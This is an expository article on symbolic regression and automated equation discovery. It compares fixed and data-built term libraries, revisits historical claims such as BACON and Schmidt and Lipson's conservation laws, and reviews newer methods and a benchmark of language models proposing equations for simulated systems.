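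Yao and colleagues recommend that designers test new benchmarks with documented fixed libraries before release. Tasks that such a library solves would still measure how well a program fits and combines terms. A separate group of tasks could use operators or interactions that the designers withhold from the programs under test. They also recommend reporting results for the fixed library, the language model and the union of the two on the same tasks and seeds, so that readers can see whether the language model added anything.

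Most terms in the fixed library are a single function of one variable, or such a function multiplied by another variable. The library can represent the pendulum equation, but it has no term such as sin(θ² + ω). Some of its failures therefore come from how it builds terms, even when it has the necessary operators. It also omits tangents and hyperbolic functions.

A further test supports this explanation. Yao and colleagues ran genetic programming on 30 tasks that the fixed library had failed to solve in an earlier run. The genetic programming had a larger search budget, generic mathematical operators and no help from a language model. Across five seeds, it solved between 16 and 21 of the tasks. The result cannot rank the two methods, because the tasks were chosen from the library's failures, but it shows that many of them could be solved without new operators.

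The union also gave the search more attempts than the other sources did, because the search tried every available candidate in every round. For a task with two variables, the polynomial library has 11 terms, and the language model could add up to 34. Some of the improvement might have come from the extra attempts, but probably not most of it, since the same 34 extra terms barely changed the score when added to the full library. A direct control would add the same number of polynomial terms instead.

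All of these results come from one benchmark, whose designers selected plausible, solvable equations. In a field whose laws contain less familiar functions, a fixed library could cover much less, and a language model's suggestions might matter more.

### Removing powers from a physics problem

A missing operator does less harm when the remaining ones can reproduce it without adding much complexity. In *Symbolic Density Estimators for Unnormalized Distributions*, Kanaujia, Singh and colleagues (2026) tested this on φ⁴ theory, a standard physics model that assigns a numerical field value to each point of a grid. Low-energy arrangements of these values are more probable than high-energy ones. The task is to recover the formula for the energy from a sample of arrangements.

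The method has two stages. A neural network first learns how probable each arrangement is, and symbolic regression then looks for an energy formula that explains the network's estimates. On an 8 × 8 grid, the true formula for the contribution of one point is

4x₀⁴ + 5x₀² − 2x₀x₁ − 2x₀x₂

where x₀ is the value at that point, and x₁ and x₂ are the values at the points to its right and below it.

Kanaujia and colleagues compared two symbolic regression programs, PySR and an equation learner. The equation learner is a neural network whose units perform operations such as squaring and multiplication, and whose training pushes most of its connections to zero. In the original experiment, PySR had +, −, × and separate operators for the second, third and fourth powers. In the removal experiment, both programs had only +, −, ×, sin and cos.

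| Program | Operators | Recovered formula | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| PySR | With powers | 4.01x₀⁴ + 5.17x₀² − 2.06x₀x₁ − 2.06x₀x₂ | 0.003 |
| PySR | Without powers | 3.89x₀⁴ + 5.15x₀² − 2.00x₀x₁ − 2.00x₀x₂ | 0.0085 |
| Equation learner | With powers | The four true terms and four small false ones | 0.07 |
| Equation learner | Without powers | 5.10x₀² − 2.16x₀x₁ − 1.75x₀x₂ + 2.62x₀x₃ + 0.25x₁x₂ + many further terms, including nested sines and cosines | 2.29 |

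PySR found the right terms without the power operators, because multiplication can replace them. The true formula can be written as

x₀ × (x₀ × (5 + 4 × x₀ × x₀) − 2 × (x₁ + x₂))

This arrangement has 17 nodes, well below the limit of 30 that PySR used for φ⁴ theory. A square operator would save only one node here.

The equation learner could also multiply, but it did much worse than PySR. The neural network from the first stage had an error of 0.22, and the equation learner's error was about ten times as large, whereas PySR's formula was more accurate than the network it had learned from. The same change to the primitives can therefore seriously harm one search method without harming another.

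Kanaujia and colleagues reported only one formula per program without the power operators, although PySR's results vary from run to run. When they ran PySR with those operators under 20 random seeds, only five runs returned exactly the four true terms. At least four runs used x₀⁶ in place of x₀⁴, even though a fourth-power operator was available. One success without the power operators shows that PySR can rebuild the powers, but not that it finds the formula as often without those operators as with them. The reduced set also gained a sine and a cosine, so the two sets differed by more than the missing powers.

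Kanaujia and colleagues conclude that a set of primitives is often not simply right or wrong for a problem. They argue that because programs can rebuild many functions from others, the practical question is how complex the resulting expression becomes. This is correct for φ⁴ theory. They also apply the argument to trigonometric functions, where it is weaker because no polynomial of any length equals a cosine.

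Their last experiment shows the difference. In the XY model, each grid point has an angle instead of a field value, and the true contribution of one point to the energy is

−0.71 cos(x₀ − x₁) − 0.71 cos(x₀ − x₂)

With sine and cosine available, PySR found two cosine terms close to these, and its formula explained 92% of the variation in energy. Without them, that share fell to 81%. For the equation learner, it fell only from 87% to 85%, and the formula looked simple:

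0.46x₀² + 0.14x₁² + 0.17x₂² − 0.37x₀x₁ − 0.24x₀x₂ + 0.14x₁ + 0.11x₀

The fit barely changed, but the formula lost an essential property. The true energy depends only on the differences between angles, so turning every angle by the same amount leaves it unchanged. If every angle equals x, the true contribution is always −1.42, but the polynomial gives 0.16x² + 0.25x, which rises from 0 to about 7.3 as x goes from 0 to 6 radians. The true contribution always lies between −1.42 and 1.42, so this rise is more than twice its full range.

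## Claims of discovery without prior knowledge

Researchers have sometimes reported that a program found laws of nature with little or no knowledge of the field. But people always chose the variables, the primitives, and the score (the rule that ranks candidate formulas) before the search began, and the score can itself encode knowledge of physics.

### BACON and Kepler's third law

BACON, a program that Patrick Langley began in the 1970s, is the oldest well-known case. *Rediscovering Physics with BACON.3* describes how one version used a few simple rules to rediscover forms of the ideal gas law, Kepler's third law and other laws, and presents this range as evidence that the program is general. Under Kepler's third law, the cube of a planet's average distance from the Sun, D, is proportional to the square of its orbital period, P.

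Langley and Zytkow (1988), in *Data-Driven Approaches to Empirical Discovery*, list the three rules that BACON applies to a pair of columns:

- If the values in both columns rise together, calculate their ratio.
- If one rises as the other falls, calculate their product.
- If the values in a column are nearly constant, propose that they are always constant.

The program treats each new column like a measured one, so it can build ratios of products and products of ratios. Miller and Banerjee (2025), who rebuilt BACON in a modern programming language for *The BACON system for equation discovery from scientific data*, trace the steps for three invented planets:

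| Planet | D | P | D/P | D²/P | D²/P² | D³/P² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 4 | 8 | 0.5 | 2 | 0.25 | 1 |
| C | 9 | 27 | 0.333 | 3 | 0.111 | 1 |

D and P rise together, so the program divides them. D/P falls as D rises, so it multiplies those two columns and gets D²/P. That column rises with P, so it divides by P and gets D²/P², which falls as D rises. Multiplying by D gives D³/P², which is 1 for every planet.

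The search is small. In Miller and Banerjee's version, the lowest step limit that still lets the program reach Kepler's law leaves only ten possible combinations of D and P.

### Who chose the columns

Chalmers, French and Hofstadter (1992) argued that BACON is a flawed model of human thought because it starts from representations that people coded by hand. In their view, it skips high-level perception, the process of making sense of complex data at an abstract level. Before BACON found Kepler's law, a person had picked two quantities out of everything astronomers record and arranged them with one row per planet. Chalmers and colleagues also rejected the possible defense that a separate module could supply such representations, because they held that perception cannot be separated from the rest of thinking.

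Langley and Zytkow had made a more modest claim four years earlier. They accepted that scientists such as Ohm and Coulomb had worked differently from the program, and called BACON a "sufficient" model, one that can find the same laws without using their methods. They also acknowledged that the user supplies the variables and the values to test. Their position answers the complaint that BACON is historically inaccurate, but it leaves open how much of the discovery people had done before the program ran.

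In *Laboratory Replication of Scientific Discovery Processes*, 14 people received the planetary distances and periods as unlabeled numbers. Four found Kepler's law and a fifth came very close, using heuristics similar to BACON's. Kepler himself worked on Tycho Brahe's observations for seventeen years before finding the law in 1618, according to Heeffer's *Models of Scientific Discovery*. BACON may therefore be a fair model of how people relate two columns of numbers once they have them, but being given only those two columns seems to remove much of the difficulty.

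BACON did go beyond the variables it received in one respect, by creating a numerical property for substances. Langley and Zytkow describe a simulated experiment in which the program mixes two substances and records the final temperature. A name such as "mercury" cannot be used in an equation, so the program gave each substance a number, taken from a coefficient that changed when the second substance changed. At first the resulting relation was true by definition. When the program then changed the first substance, the stored numbers also fitted the new results, which the definition did not guarantee. The numbers were specific heats: 1 for water, 0.456 for ethyl alcohol and 0.0332 for mercury. A person had still decided that the experiment should vary substance, mass and temperature.

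### Sines supplied in advance

Heeffer's best evidence against BACON concerns refraction, the bending of light as it passes from one medium to another. Under the law of refraction, the sines of the angles of incidence and refraction have a constant ratio for any pair of media. BACON.4 had no rule for trying trigonometric functions, and its developers wrote that they "simply told the system to examine the sines". Once it had the two columns of sines, it needed only one division to find the constant ratio. A later version instead received the lengths of two sides of a right triangle, but their ratio is the sine.

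Heeffer also looked at the data that scientists before Kepler actually had. Ptolemy's table for light passing from air into water, from the second century, fits this formula exactly at all eight angles:

r = 0.825i − 0.0025i²

where i is the angle of incidence and r the angle of refraction, both in degrees. At 80° the table gives 50°, while the sine law gives about 48°. Ancient astronomers often built tables in which successive differences shrank by equal steps, and Heeffer concludes that Ptolemy's table came about in this way. A program that fitted polynomials to the historical table would have found a perfect match to the wrong law, because an assumed form was already in the data.

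Heeffer also makes a weaker objection, that the formula P = (11/60)D² + (17/12)D − 3/5 fits the three invented planets exactly too, and suspects that the developers set up BACON's rules to find Kepler's law instead. Some polynomial of degree two or less passes through any three points with different D, so the quadratic's exact fit is unsurprising. A fourth planet at D = 16 would distinguish between the two formulas, since Kepler's law gives a period of 64 and the quadratic gives 69.

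Supplying the form of an answer can also distort a comparison between programs. Miller and Banerjee tested PySR and BACON.6, another version of BACON, on eight values of a function from the mathematics of shared birthdays. They gave BACON.6 the correct powers of n, so it had to find only the coefficients, whereas PySR had to find the whole formula. BACON.6's error was about 7,000 times smaller than PySR's, which they present as a strength of its heuristics.

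### Schmidt and Lipson's conservation laws

In 2009 Michael Schmidt and Hod Lipson reported in *Science* that a genetic programming system had discovered Hamiltonians, Lagrangians and other laws from recorded motion, "without any prior knowledge about physics". For a simple mechanical system, the Hamiltonian is the total energy, which stays constant as the system moves. The Lagrangian is the kinetic energy minus the potential energy, and the equations of motion follow from it.

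A search for conserved quantities cannot simply reward formulas whose values stay constant, because sin²θ + cos²θ equals 1 for any motion. Schmidt and Lipson therefore scored a formula by whether it predicted how pairs of variables change relative to each other. Hillar and Sommer (2012), in *Comment on the Article "Distilling Free-Form Natural Laws from Experimental Data"*, showed that the published score for systems with more than two variables cannot distinguish one formula from another.

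Take two of the variables, x and y. Let R be the measured ratio dx/dy, and let A and B be the partial derivatives of f, meaning the rates at which f changes when only x or only y changes. The published method predicts the ratio as

(B + A × R) / (A + B/R)

Multiplying the denominator by R gives A × R + B, which is the numerator. The fraction therefore equals R for any A and B, provided the denominator is not zero. For example, if R = 2, the formula 3x + y gives 7/3.5 = 2, and x − 5y gives −3/−1.5 = 2. The score penalizes the gap between the measured and predicted ratios, so every formula receives a perfect score of zero.

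Schmidt and Lipson had done this calculation for the Hamiltonian of a double pendulum, one pendulum hanging from another, and took the match as confirmation, but any other function would have matched as well. Hillar and Sommer also tried the score on Schmidt and Lipson's recordings of a simple oscillator, and the score was flat there too.

A flat score could not have guided a search to the reported laws, so Hillar and Sommer inferred that the program had used a different one. They think it probably rewarded formulas for which

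B/A + R or B/A − R

is close to zero. Let x be a position and y its velocity v, and let a be the acceleration, so that R = v/a. The version with the plus sign then requires

a × B + v × A = 0

Hamilton's equations, the standard laws of motion for a Hamiltonian, give A = −a and B = v for a unit mass, so the Hamiltonian satisfies this condition. Any function of the Hamiltonian, such as its square, also satisfies it. Hillar and Sommer suggest that the limit on formula size may have led the program to the simplest version.

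The minus sign leads to Lagrangians. If the kinetic energy is ½mv², then B = mv and the condition becomes A = ma. For a Lagrangian, A is the force, so this is Newton's second law. The double pendulum's kinetic energy is more complicated, so a search using this score could not find its Lagrangian. Schmidt and Lipson found the double pendulum's Hamiltonian but not its Lagrangian, which supports the reconstruction.

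Hillar and Sommer conclude that the claim of no prior physics appears to be false. Their argument is less convincing for a system with one position and one velocity, because there the condition with the plus sign requires only that f be conserved, meaning that it does not change over time. With several positions and velocities, f is conserved as long as the changes due to all the variables cancel in total. Requiring the changes due to one position and its velocity to cancel on their own is an extra condition that comes from Hamilton's equations.

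*Science* eventually rejected the comment, but this does not affect the cancellation, which takes two lines to check. Which score Schmidt and Lipson used is less certain, because Hillar and Sommer inferred it from the two-variable version and the published results.

Hills, Grütter and Hudson (2015) avoided the problem in *An algorithm for discovering Lagrangians automatically from data* by stating openly that they had built in the principle of least action, from which the equations of motion for any Lagrangian follow. They also had to exclude formulas that satisfy those equations for every possible motion, so a formula scores well only if it fits the recorded motion and fails on an unrelated one.

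The main version of Hills and colleagues' program could build only polynomials. It recovered the exact form of the Lagrangian for an oscillator whose law is a polynomial. A frictionless pendulum's Lagrangian contains a cosine, so the program could not express it exactly, even though it used a deep principle of mechanics. It returned a five-term polynomial that predicted the motion well but that Hills and colleagues could not easily relate to the standard form. They later identified it as a local approximation.

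### A benchmark that withholds the form of the answer

Physicists call the assumed form of a model an ansatz. Ji, Wang and Sun (2026) designed *UNSATZ*, a benchmark released in November 2026, to test whether language models can construct one. It contains 80 simulated systems from 20 domains such as mechanics, ecology and chemical reactions. A program generates each system from a private seed, and in 12 domains it discards any that match one of 300 named laws, so that a model cannot just reproduce a textbook equation.

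In one ecology world, the language model can measure two populations and control the supply of a nutrient. The true equations also involve two hidden resources, which the instructions do not mention. The model has a fixed budget for experiments. It can start the populations at different levels, hold one constant, or suddenly add to it. It can also use part of its budget to read the value of a hidden variable. It then proposes equations, and a separate program fits their coefficients.

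The final equations must predict experiments that the model never saw, including more extreme starting conditions, new interventions and much longer runs. For worlds without randomness, a model solves the world if its average error is below a tenth of the system's own variation, even on the hardest group of tests. The nine language models had these results:

| Model | All worlds (80) | Change over time (36) | Change over space and time (12) | Static or causal (16) | Random (16) |
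|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 6 Astra | 48 | 18 | 12 | 9 | 9 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 38 | 10 | 12 | 9 | 7 |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 24 | 4 | 12 | 7 | 1 |
| Grok 4.6 | 23 | 5 | 9 | 6 | 3 |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 23 | 8 | 10 | 3 | 2 |
| GLM 5.3 | 22 | 7 | 8 | 6 | 1 |
| DeepSeek v4.1 Flash | 18 | 4 | 9 | 0 | 5 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 17 | 3 | 7 | 6 | 1 |
| Kimi K3 | 17 | 4 | 9 | 3 | 1 |

GPT's lead over Claude is statistically significant, as is Claude's over Muse Spark, but the other seven models are too close to rank. On the 64 worlds without randomness, GPT solved 39 and Claude 31. Nine older methods, including PySR and several forms of SINDy, solved 14 between them, though they could not choose their own experiments.

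Most failures came from the form of the equations. For each of the 490 failed attempts, Ji and colleagues fitted the true equations, with unknown coefficients, to the data the models had obtained. The fitted equations passed the hidden tests in 268 cases when the fit started from random coefficients, and in another 180 when it started from the true ones. The data were inadequate in only the remaining 42 cases.

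One of their experiments bears on the dispute over BACON's columns. Four of the models tried 18 worlds again with every hidden variable measured. They solved 17 of 72 attempts, compared with 8 before, so having all the variables was usually not enough to solve these worlds. In a network of 12 connected variables, for example, GPT and DeepSeek both identified all 16 connections, but DeepSeek modeled them as linear and had ten times GPT's error.

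Other results support Chalmers and colleagues' emphasis on choosing what to represent. Some worlds include measurements that are pure noise or a copy of another signal, and the instructions include a warning about this. Even so, 115 of the 127 final models for those worlds included predictions for at least one such measurement.

Ji and colleagues still tell the language models which quantities they can measure and control, and have them write equations in a language with a fixed vocabulary that includes powers, exponentials, logarithms, sines and saturating responses. The worlds are written in the same language, so the models can always express the true equations. A model can also pass without finding those equations. Of 230 successful answers, 224 had different terms from the true equations, and 25 had a different number of hidden variables. GPT solved the ecology world with equations that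 mixed up which population uses which resource.

### The claims that survive

Each claim can be restated with its inputs included:

| Case | Variables supplied | Primitives supplied | Score supplied | Claim that survives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BACON, Kepler's law | Distance and period | Ratios, products and linear relations | Nearly constant values | It found the powers 3 and 2 |
| BACON.4, refraction | Sines of both angles | The same | The same | It found that their ratio is constant |
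| BACON, mixing substances | Masses, temperatures and names of substances | The same | The same | It found the law and assigned the specific heats |
| Schmidt and Lipson | Positions and velocities | Operators that can form a cosine | Probably a consequence of mechanics | It found formulas for energy in a form that the score favored |
| Hills and colleagues | Positions and velocities | Polynomial terms | The principle of least action | It found one exact Lagrangian and useful approximations |
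| Unsatz | Measurable and controllable quantities | A language that contains the answer | Prediction of unseen experiments | The best model found equations that predict well in 48 of 80 worlds |

BACON still discovered relations that the user had not written down when it found Kepler's law and specific heat. For refraction, the user supplied the sines, which left so little to find that calling the result a "rediscovery" overstates it. Schmidt and Lipson's program may well have found the energy of a double pendulum without anyone entering its formula, but the published score cannot explain how, and the most likely replacement for that score relies on physics that Schmidt and Lipson said the program did not use.

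## Methods that build the library from the data

Several methods let the data supply part of the library, so the user doesn't have to guess every term in advance. Lou and colleagues arrange such methods on a scale from closed libraries, through expandable ones that generate extra terms, to open-form methods that build whole equations from operators. All of these methods still require a person to make some choices.

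### Fractions from simple terms

Standard SINDy can't discover a fraction with an unknown constant in its denominator, because it adjusts only the number in front of each term. Such fractions are common in biology. Suppose a substance enters a cell at a constant rate of 0.6 while an enzyme breaks it down. Its concentration x follows

dx/dt = 0.6 − 1.5x/(0.3 + x)

The fraction levels off at 1.5 for large x, because the enzyme can work only so fast. To list it as a library term, the user would need to know the 0.3. Multiplying both sides by 0.3 + x removes the fraction:

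0.3 dx/dt + x·dx/dt = 0.18 − 0.9x

Dividing by 0.3 and rearranging gives

dx/dt = 0.6 − 3x − (10/3)x·dx/dt

The unknown constant now affects only the coefficients, which regression can fit. The rate of change, however, appears on both sides.

SINDy-PI (the letters stand for "parallel implicit") handles equations of this kind. Kaptanoglu and Kaheman, in *SINDy-PI Feature Overview*, apply it to about 4,000 noise-free values of x. Their library has ten terms: 1, x, x², x³, x⁴, and the same five multiplied by dx/dt. An ordinary regression on this library would return dx/dt = dx/dt, which is true but useless. SINDy-PI instead puts each term on the left in turn and fits it with the other nine. Two of the ten results were

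dx/dt = 0.600 − 3.000x − 3.333x·dx/dt

x = 0.200 − 0.333 dx/dt − 1.111x·dx/dt

These are the same law in different arrangements. However, the solver failed for x³, and the equation for x⁴ was not a rearrangement of the law. Kaptanoglu and Kaheman suggest choosing the equation with the smallest error in dx/dt on test data, or one with few terms. In their test simulation nearly all the equations performed well, so prediction alone would not have identified the correct one.

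Every equation built from these ten terms has the form P(x) + Q(x)·dx/dt = 0, where P and Q are polynomials of degree four or less. The terms can therefore represent any ratio of two such polynomials, whatever the constants in the denominator, but not a square root or a sine.

A missing term can again lead to a wrong equation that fits well. In a second example, a wave equation contains the fraction 2/(1 + u). Multiplying by 1 + u turns the fraction into the constant 2, but Kaptanoglu and Kaheman's 14-term library has no constant. The best-scoring of the 14 equations explained 99.3% of the variation in its left-hand term, yet it included the slope of u on its own, which the true law does not.

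### Learning the numbers inside a term

Another approach leaves adjustable numbers inside the library terms, as Yao and colleagues' fixed library did. Basiri and Nicholson point out that ADAM-SINDy, which takes this approach, learns parameters such as frequencies and exponents, but that the user still chooses the family of functions.

Adjustable numbers also make the fit harder, because the error can have several low points. Suppose the law contains sin(5x), the data are spread evenly between −10 and 10, and the program improves its guess for the frequency in small steps. If the program starts within about 0.3 of the true value, it reaches 5. If it starts at 4.6, it would settle near 4.55, where the term explains only about 5% of the variation. These programs therefore need good starting values or many attempts.

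### How AutoSINDy builds a library

AutoSINDy, which Basiri and Nicholson developed, lets genetic programming propose the terms and leaves the final choice to sparse regression. It has three stages.

1. **Discover.** PySR searches for formulas for each variable's rate of change, using three random samples of 400 measurements. The program keeps the best formula of every size, because a short formula that fits poorly may still contain a correct term.
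2. **Curate.** The program splits each formula into the terms it adds together and removes their coefficients, so 3x² + 2 sin y yields x² and sin y. It then goes through the terms from simplest to most complex and rejects any that correlate too strongly with one it has already kept.
3. **Identify.** Weak-form SINDy selects terms from the resulting library and fits their coefficients.

The weak form deals with the noise that differentiation amplifies. The program picks a smooth, bell-shaped function φ(t) that is zero outside a short window of time. It multiplies both sides of the equation by φ and integrates over the window. For the pendulum, this gives

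∫φ(dω/dt) dt = −a∫φ sin θ dt − b∫φω dt

Integration by parts moves the derivative from ω to φ. Since φ is zero at both ends of the window, nothing else is left over:

−∫φ′ω dt = −a∫φ sin θ dt − b∫φω dt

The program chooses φ and can compute its derivative exactly, so it never differentiates the data. Each window gives one equation for a and b, and the regression combines the equations from many windows.

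Using a weighted average can greatly reduce the effect of noise. Suppose measurements are 0.01 time units apart, with a typical error of 0.01. Estimating a rate of change from the points on either side gives a typical error of 0.7. The weighted average of the rate over a window two time units long, with φ = (1 − t²)², has a typical error of about 0.0015. But if the errors in x have variance σ², the square of a measured x is still too large by σ² on average, and using more windows doesn't correct this.

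### The AutoSINDy benchmark

Basiri and Nicholson simulated six systems at eight noise levels, from none to 20% of each variable's standard deviation. With 20 random seeds per combination of system and noise level, each method had 960 runs. A run counted as a recovery if its equations explained more than 99% of the variation in the rates of change on a noise-free path from a new starting point. A separate term score divides the number of true terms found by the number of true terms plus the number of false terms found, so it equals 1 only when a model has exactly the right terms.

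| Method | Library | Final fit | Recovery, all runs | Recovery at 20% noise | Mean term score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoSINDy | Built from data | Weak form | 89.7% | 67.5% | 0.78 |
| AutoSINDy variant | Built from data | Estimated derivatives | 75.5% | 0% | 0.65 |
| Standard SINDy | Fixed | Estimated derivatives | 45.0% | 0% | 0.23 |
| Weak SINDy | Fixed | Weak form | 25.9% | 1.7% | 0.10 |
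| PySR alone | None | Estimated derivatives | 22.3% | 1.7% | 0.49 |

AutoSINDy and Weak SINDy have the same final stage and differ only in the library, so the gap between AutoSINDy's 89.7% and Weak SINDy's 25.9% comes from the library. With estimated derivatives instead of the weak form, the figures are 75.5% for AutoSINDy and 45.0% for the fixed library. The weak form improved AutoSINDy's accuracy but worsened the fixed library's results overall.

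With noisy data, the fixed library of polynomials, sines and cosines produced enormous equations. The table counts the operators in each model:

| System | True equations | Standard SINDy, median | AutoSINDy, median | Recovery, standard SINDy | Recovery, AutoSINDy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmonic oscillator | 3 | 92 | 4 | 38.1% | 91.9% |
| Damped pendulum | 4 | 187 | 5 | 30.6% | 90.0% |
| Modulated oscillator | 5 | 128 | 4 | 66.9% | 98.1% |
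| Van der Pol oscillator | 6 | 274 | 8 | 63.8% | 98.1% |
| Duffing oscillator | 6 | 11 | 7 | 0% | 70.0% |
| Complex Lorenz system | 15 | 46 | 13 | 70.6% | 90.0% |

SINDy writes a coefficient in front of every term, even when the coefficient is 1, so a perfect Van der Pol model would have 8 operators. Standard SINDy passed the recovery test on that system in 63.8% of runs, although its median model had 274 operators.

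The Complex Lorenz system is the only one with a term that the fixed library lacked, x₁ sin(x₀ + x₂). Expanding the sine doesn't help, because it gives products such as sin x₀ × cos x₂, and the library allowed only one sine or cosine per term. Standard SINDy approximated the missing term with many others, with little loss of accuracy in its predictions. Without noise, standard SINDy, AutoSINDy and even a plain cubic polynomial library all explained 99.4% of the variation on the new path. The recovery rate on this system is therefore a poor guide to whether a method found the sine.

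The pendulum gives clearer evidence, because Basiri and Nicholson tested it outside the training range. They trained on swings from −1.88 to 2.70 radians and then started the models 0.1 radians from the top. A cubic model that explained 99.9% of the variation in the earlier test diverged. The AutoSINDy variant followed the true motion almost exactly. It had found −5.01 sin x₀ − 0.252x₁, whose coefficients are close to the true values of −5 and −0.25.

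The setup favors AutoSINDy partly because the fixed library was large for the systems it had to describe. With a cubic polynomial library and no noise, standard SINDy passed on all six systems and found exactly the right terms for the three whose laws are polynomial. A small library that suits the system can therefore do just as well, although choosing it requires some knowledge of the law.

PySR alone was also subject to the eight-node cap described earlier. The third Complex Lorenz equation needs more than eight nodes in any arrangement, so PySR alone could not have produced it. In AutoSINDy, the same cap applied only to the individual formulas that PySR generated, and the final regression could add their terms together into a longer equation. This difference probably explains part of AutoSINDy's advantage over PySR.

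### What AutoSINDy leaves fixed

AutoSINDy's PySR stage could use only +, −, ×, sin, cos, square and cube, and its settings did not allow a sine or cosine inside another. These operators can express all six test systems but not the enzyme law, which requires division. Basiri and Nicholson say that the method needs no prior knowledge of a system's mathematical form, but the hand-picked operators included sine and cosine, and half of the test systems contain one of them.

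Allowing longer formulas can make results worse when the data are noisy. When Basiri and Nicholson raised the size limit from 8 nodes to 12, the mean term score without noise rose from 0.88 to 0.89. At 5% noise, it fell from 0.81 to 0.70 because the longer formulas introduced false terms.

The curation stage can also delete a true term, because its pruning step keeps the simpler of two collinear terms. The modulated oscillator's damping term is x₁ cos x₀, but the training data covered only small swings, where cos x₀ stays close to 1 and the term closely resembles x₁. The program kept the simpler x₁ in 118 of 160 runs, and 117 of those models still passed the recovery test. The same could happen with a pendulum. If its angles are spread evenly between −1 and 1 radian, θ and sin θ have a correlation of about 0.999. A program that rejects correlations above 0.99 would keep θ and discard the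 sine, even if PySR had found it.

### Growing libraries for partial differential equations

Partial differential equations offer many more possible terms. Lou and colleagues describe several programs that expand the library during the search. EPDE combines sparse regression with an evolutionary algorithm that generates new terms. DLGA-PDE encodes an equation as lists of numbers, where 0 stands for u, 1 for its first derivative in space and 2 for its second. The equation for a contaminant that drifts and spreads,

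uₜ = −μuₓ + Duₓₓ

becomes [1], {[1], [2]}, in which the first list gives the order of the time derivative. The algorithm recombines and mutates these lists, so it can produce products of derivatives that the user never wrote down. However, no sequence of derivative orders encodes sin u or 1/(1 + u). Lou and colleagues regard this as a basic limit of such methods, which can only select and recombine a finite set of predefined fragments.

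Open-form methods build equations from operators and variables, which allows more kinds of equations but makes the search much larger. SGA-PDE evolves expression trees and can find terms with fractions and nested functions. DISCOVER uses reinforcement learning to train a neural network, rewarding it for equations that fit well. EqGPT combines a generative model with prior mathematical knowledge. Lou and colleagues write that EqGPT used experimental data to find a previously unreported equation for steep water waves close to breaking.

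### Fixed and growing libraries for symmetries

*LieDiscover* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) compares fixed and growing libraries on a related problem, finding the symmetries of an equation. A symmetry is a change that turns every solution into another solution. The heat equation, for example, is the same at all times, so delaying a solution by an hour gives another solution. A program can describe a continuous symmetry by how much each small step changes the time, the position and the measured quantity u. If it writes these changes as weighted sums of library terms, the library limits which symmetries it can find.

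Their program, LieDiscover, starts with only a constant and the variables. A neural network then proposes one term at a time. Reinforcement learning rewards terms that increase the number of independent symmetries, with a small bonus for short ones. At the end, the program removes terms that it does not need. The comparison method, LieNLSD, uses a fixed library. The table shows how many symmetries each method found in three runs, with the final number of library terms in parentheses:

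| Equation | Fixed library | Growing library |
|---|---|---|
| Potential Burgers | 5 (10) | 6 (7) |
| Heat | 5–7 (10) | 9 (8) |
| Korteweg–de Vries | 4 (10) | 4 (4) |
| Damped Burgers | 2 (10) | 3 (5) |
| Forced transport | 4 (10) | 15–16 (10–11) |
| Wave | 20 (15) | 22 (17–19) |
| Schrödinger | 6 (21) | 8 (15–18) |
| Reaction–diffusion | 5 (21) | 5 (6–10) |

The damped Burgers equation is the clearest case. Its third symmetry shifts the position by a small multiple of e⁻ᵗ and lowers u by the same amount. The fixed library had no exponential, so it could not express this symmetry. LieDiscover added e⁻ᵗ in all three runs. The large difference for forced transport is less informative, because that equation has infinitely many symmetries, as do the heat and wave equations. For these three, the number of symmetries found depends on which functions a program tries.

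A fixed library can fail even when no terms are missing. Li, Ma and colleagues also built one with every function that LieDiscover's rules allowed, and solved for all the symmetries at once. The library contained the exponential, but this method returned no acceptable answer for the damped Burgers, wave or reaction–diffusion equations. Growing a small library can therefore succeed when using a large fixed one fails, even if both allow the same functions.

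The neural network was not always responsible for this success. A program that drew terms at random with the same budget did equally well on the potential Burgers, heat and damped Burgers equations. The network helped when more terms were needed, raising the share of attainable symmetries from 67% to 90% on forced transport.

LieDiscover could miss a symmetry even when its library contained every term it needed. For the Schrödinger equation, it found eight of nine reference symmetries. Li, Ma and colleagues then gave it a library that could express all nine, but the program rejected the full set because its estimates varied too much between samples of the data.

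People set limits on how LieDiscover's library can grow. They restrict what may appear inside a sine or cosine, and they cap both the length and the number of proposed terms. The program also needs the governing equation before it can look for symmetries. It finds that equation with weak-form SINDy, which still needs a complete library of candidate terms, even though the symmetry search no longer does.

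### Language models that guide the search

A language model's training data covers far more functions than any user would list, so the model could be a useful source of primitives. Systems differ in how much control they give it. In LaSR, a language model summarizes what successful formulas have in common as short verbal concepts, which then guide the search toward similar formulas. If the operators stay the same, the concepts change the order in which the search tries formulas but do not expand the set it can produce. They brought no visible benefit on LSR-Synth, the benchmark of invented equations. *Coupled Harness-Model Evolution for Scientific Equation Discovery* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) collects published scores, which are 16.0% for LaSR and 29.5% for PySR at the 1% tolerance.

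*Language models guide symbolic equation discovery by controlling search* (Xie, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares several roles for a language model. In the paper's main system, LLM-PySR, the language model chooses the variables, operators, transformations and maximum depth. PySR then searches within those choices, and fixed numerical rules determine which formulas to keep. After each round, the language model receives a summary of what worked and can revise its choices.

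They tested the roles on 74 equations from physics lectures and measured the share of predictions within 10% of the true value:

| Role of the language model | Predictions within 10% | Average tokens used |
|---|---|---|
| Chooses the operators and other search settings | 95.8% | 91,000 |
| Chooses which of PySR's formulas to keep | 95.2% | 103,000 |
| None (PySR alone) | 92.2% | 0 |
| Writes the form of the equations | 89.2% | 450,000 |

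Using the language model to choose operators gave the most accurate predictions and used the fewest tokens, the pieces of text that the model reads and writes. The differences between uses are modest compared with the variation between equations, and the scores measure how well a formula predicts, not whether it has the right form.

Xie and colleagues also give a name to the danger of this approach. Let F₀ be all the formulas that PySR could write with the full operator set, and let F be those that remain after the language model has made its choices. The pruning bias is

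(lowest possible error in F) − (lowest possible error in F₀)

The pruning bias is zero if the smaller set still contains a best formula. Searching a smaller set is easier and less likely to fit noise, so the language model helps only when these gains outweigh the pruning bias.

Because this definition uses prediction error, the pruning bias can be small even when the search can no longer find the true law. For example, if the language model dropped the sine from a search on small pendulum swings, the cubic approximation would keep the bias tiny.

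Xie and colleagues also applied LLM-PySR to batteries, for which nobody knows the true equation. It related a battery's lifetime to the largest early drop in its discharge curve, d:

log₁₀(lifetime) = 3.208 − 9.535d + 4.475|0.0411 − d|

The formula explained 83% of the variation among 40 new batteries. It has a bend at d = 0.0411, where the slope changes from −14.0 to −5.1. The system selected d from 11 features that people had already calculated from the measurements, so finding the variable partly meant choosing from a list.

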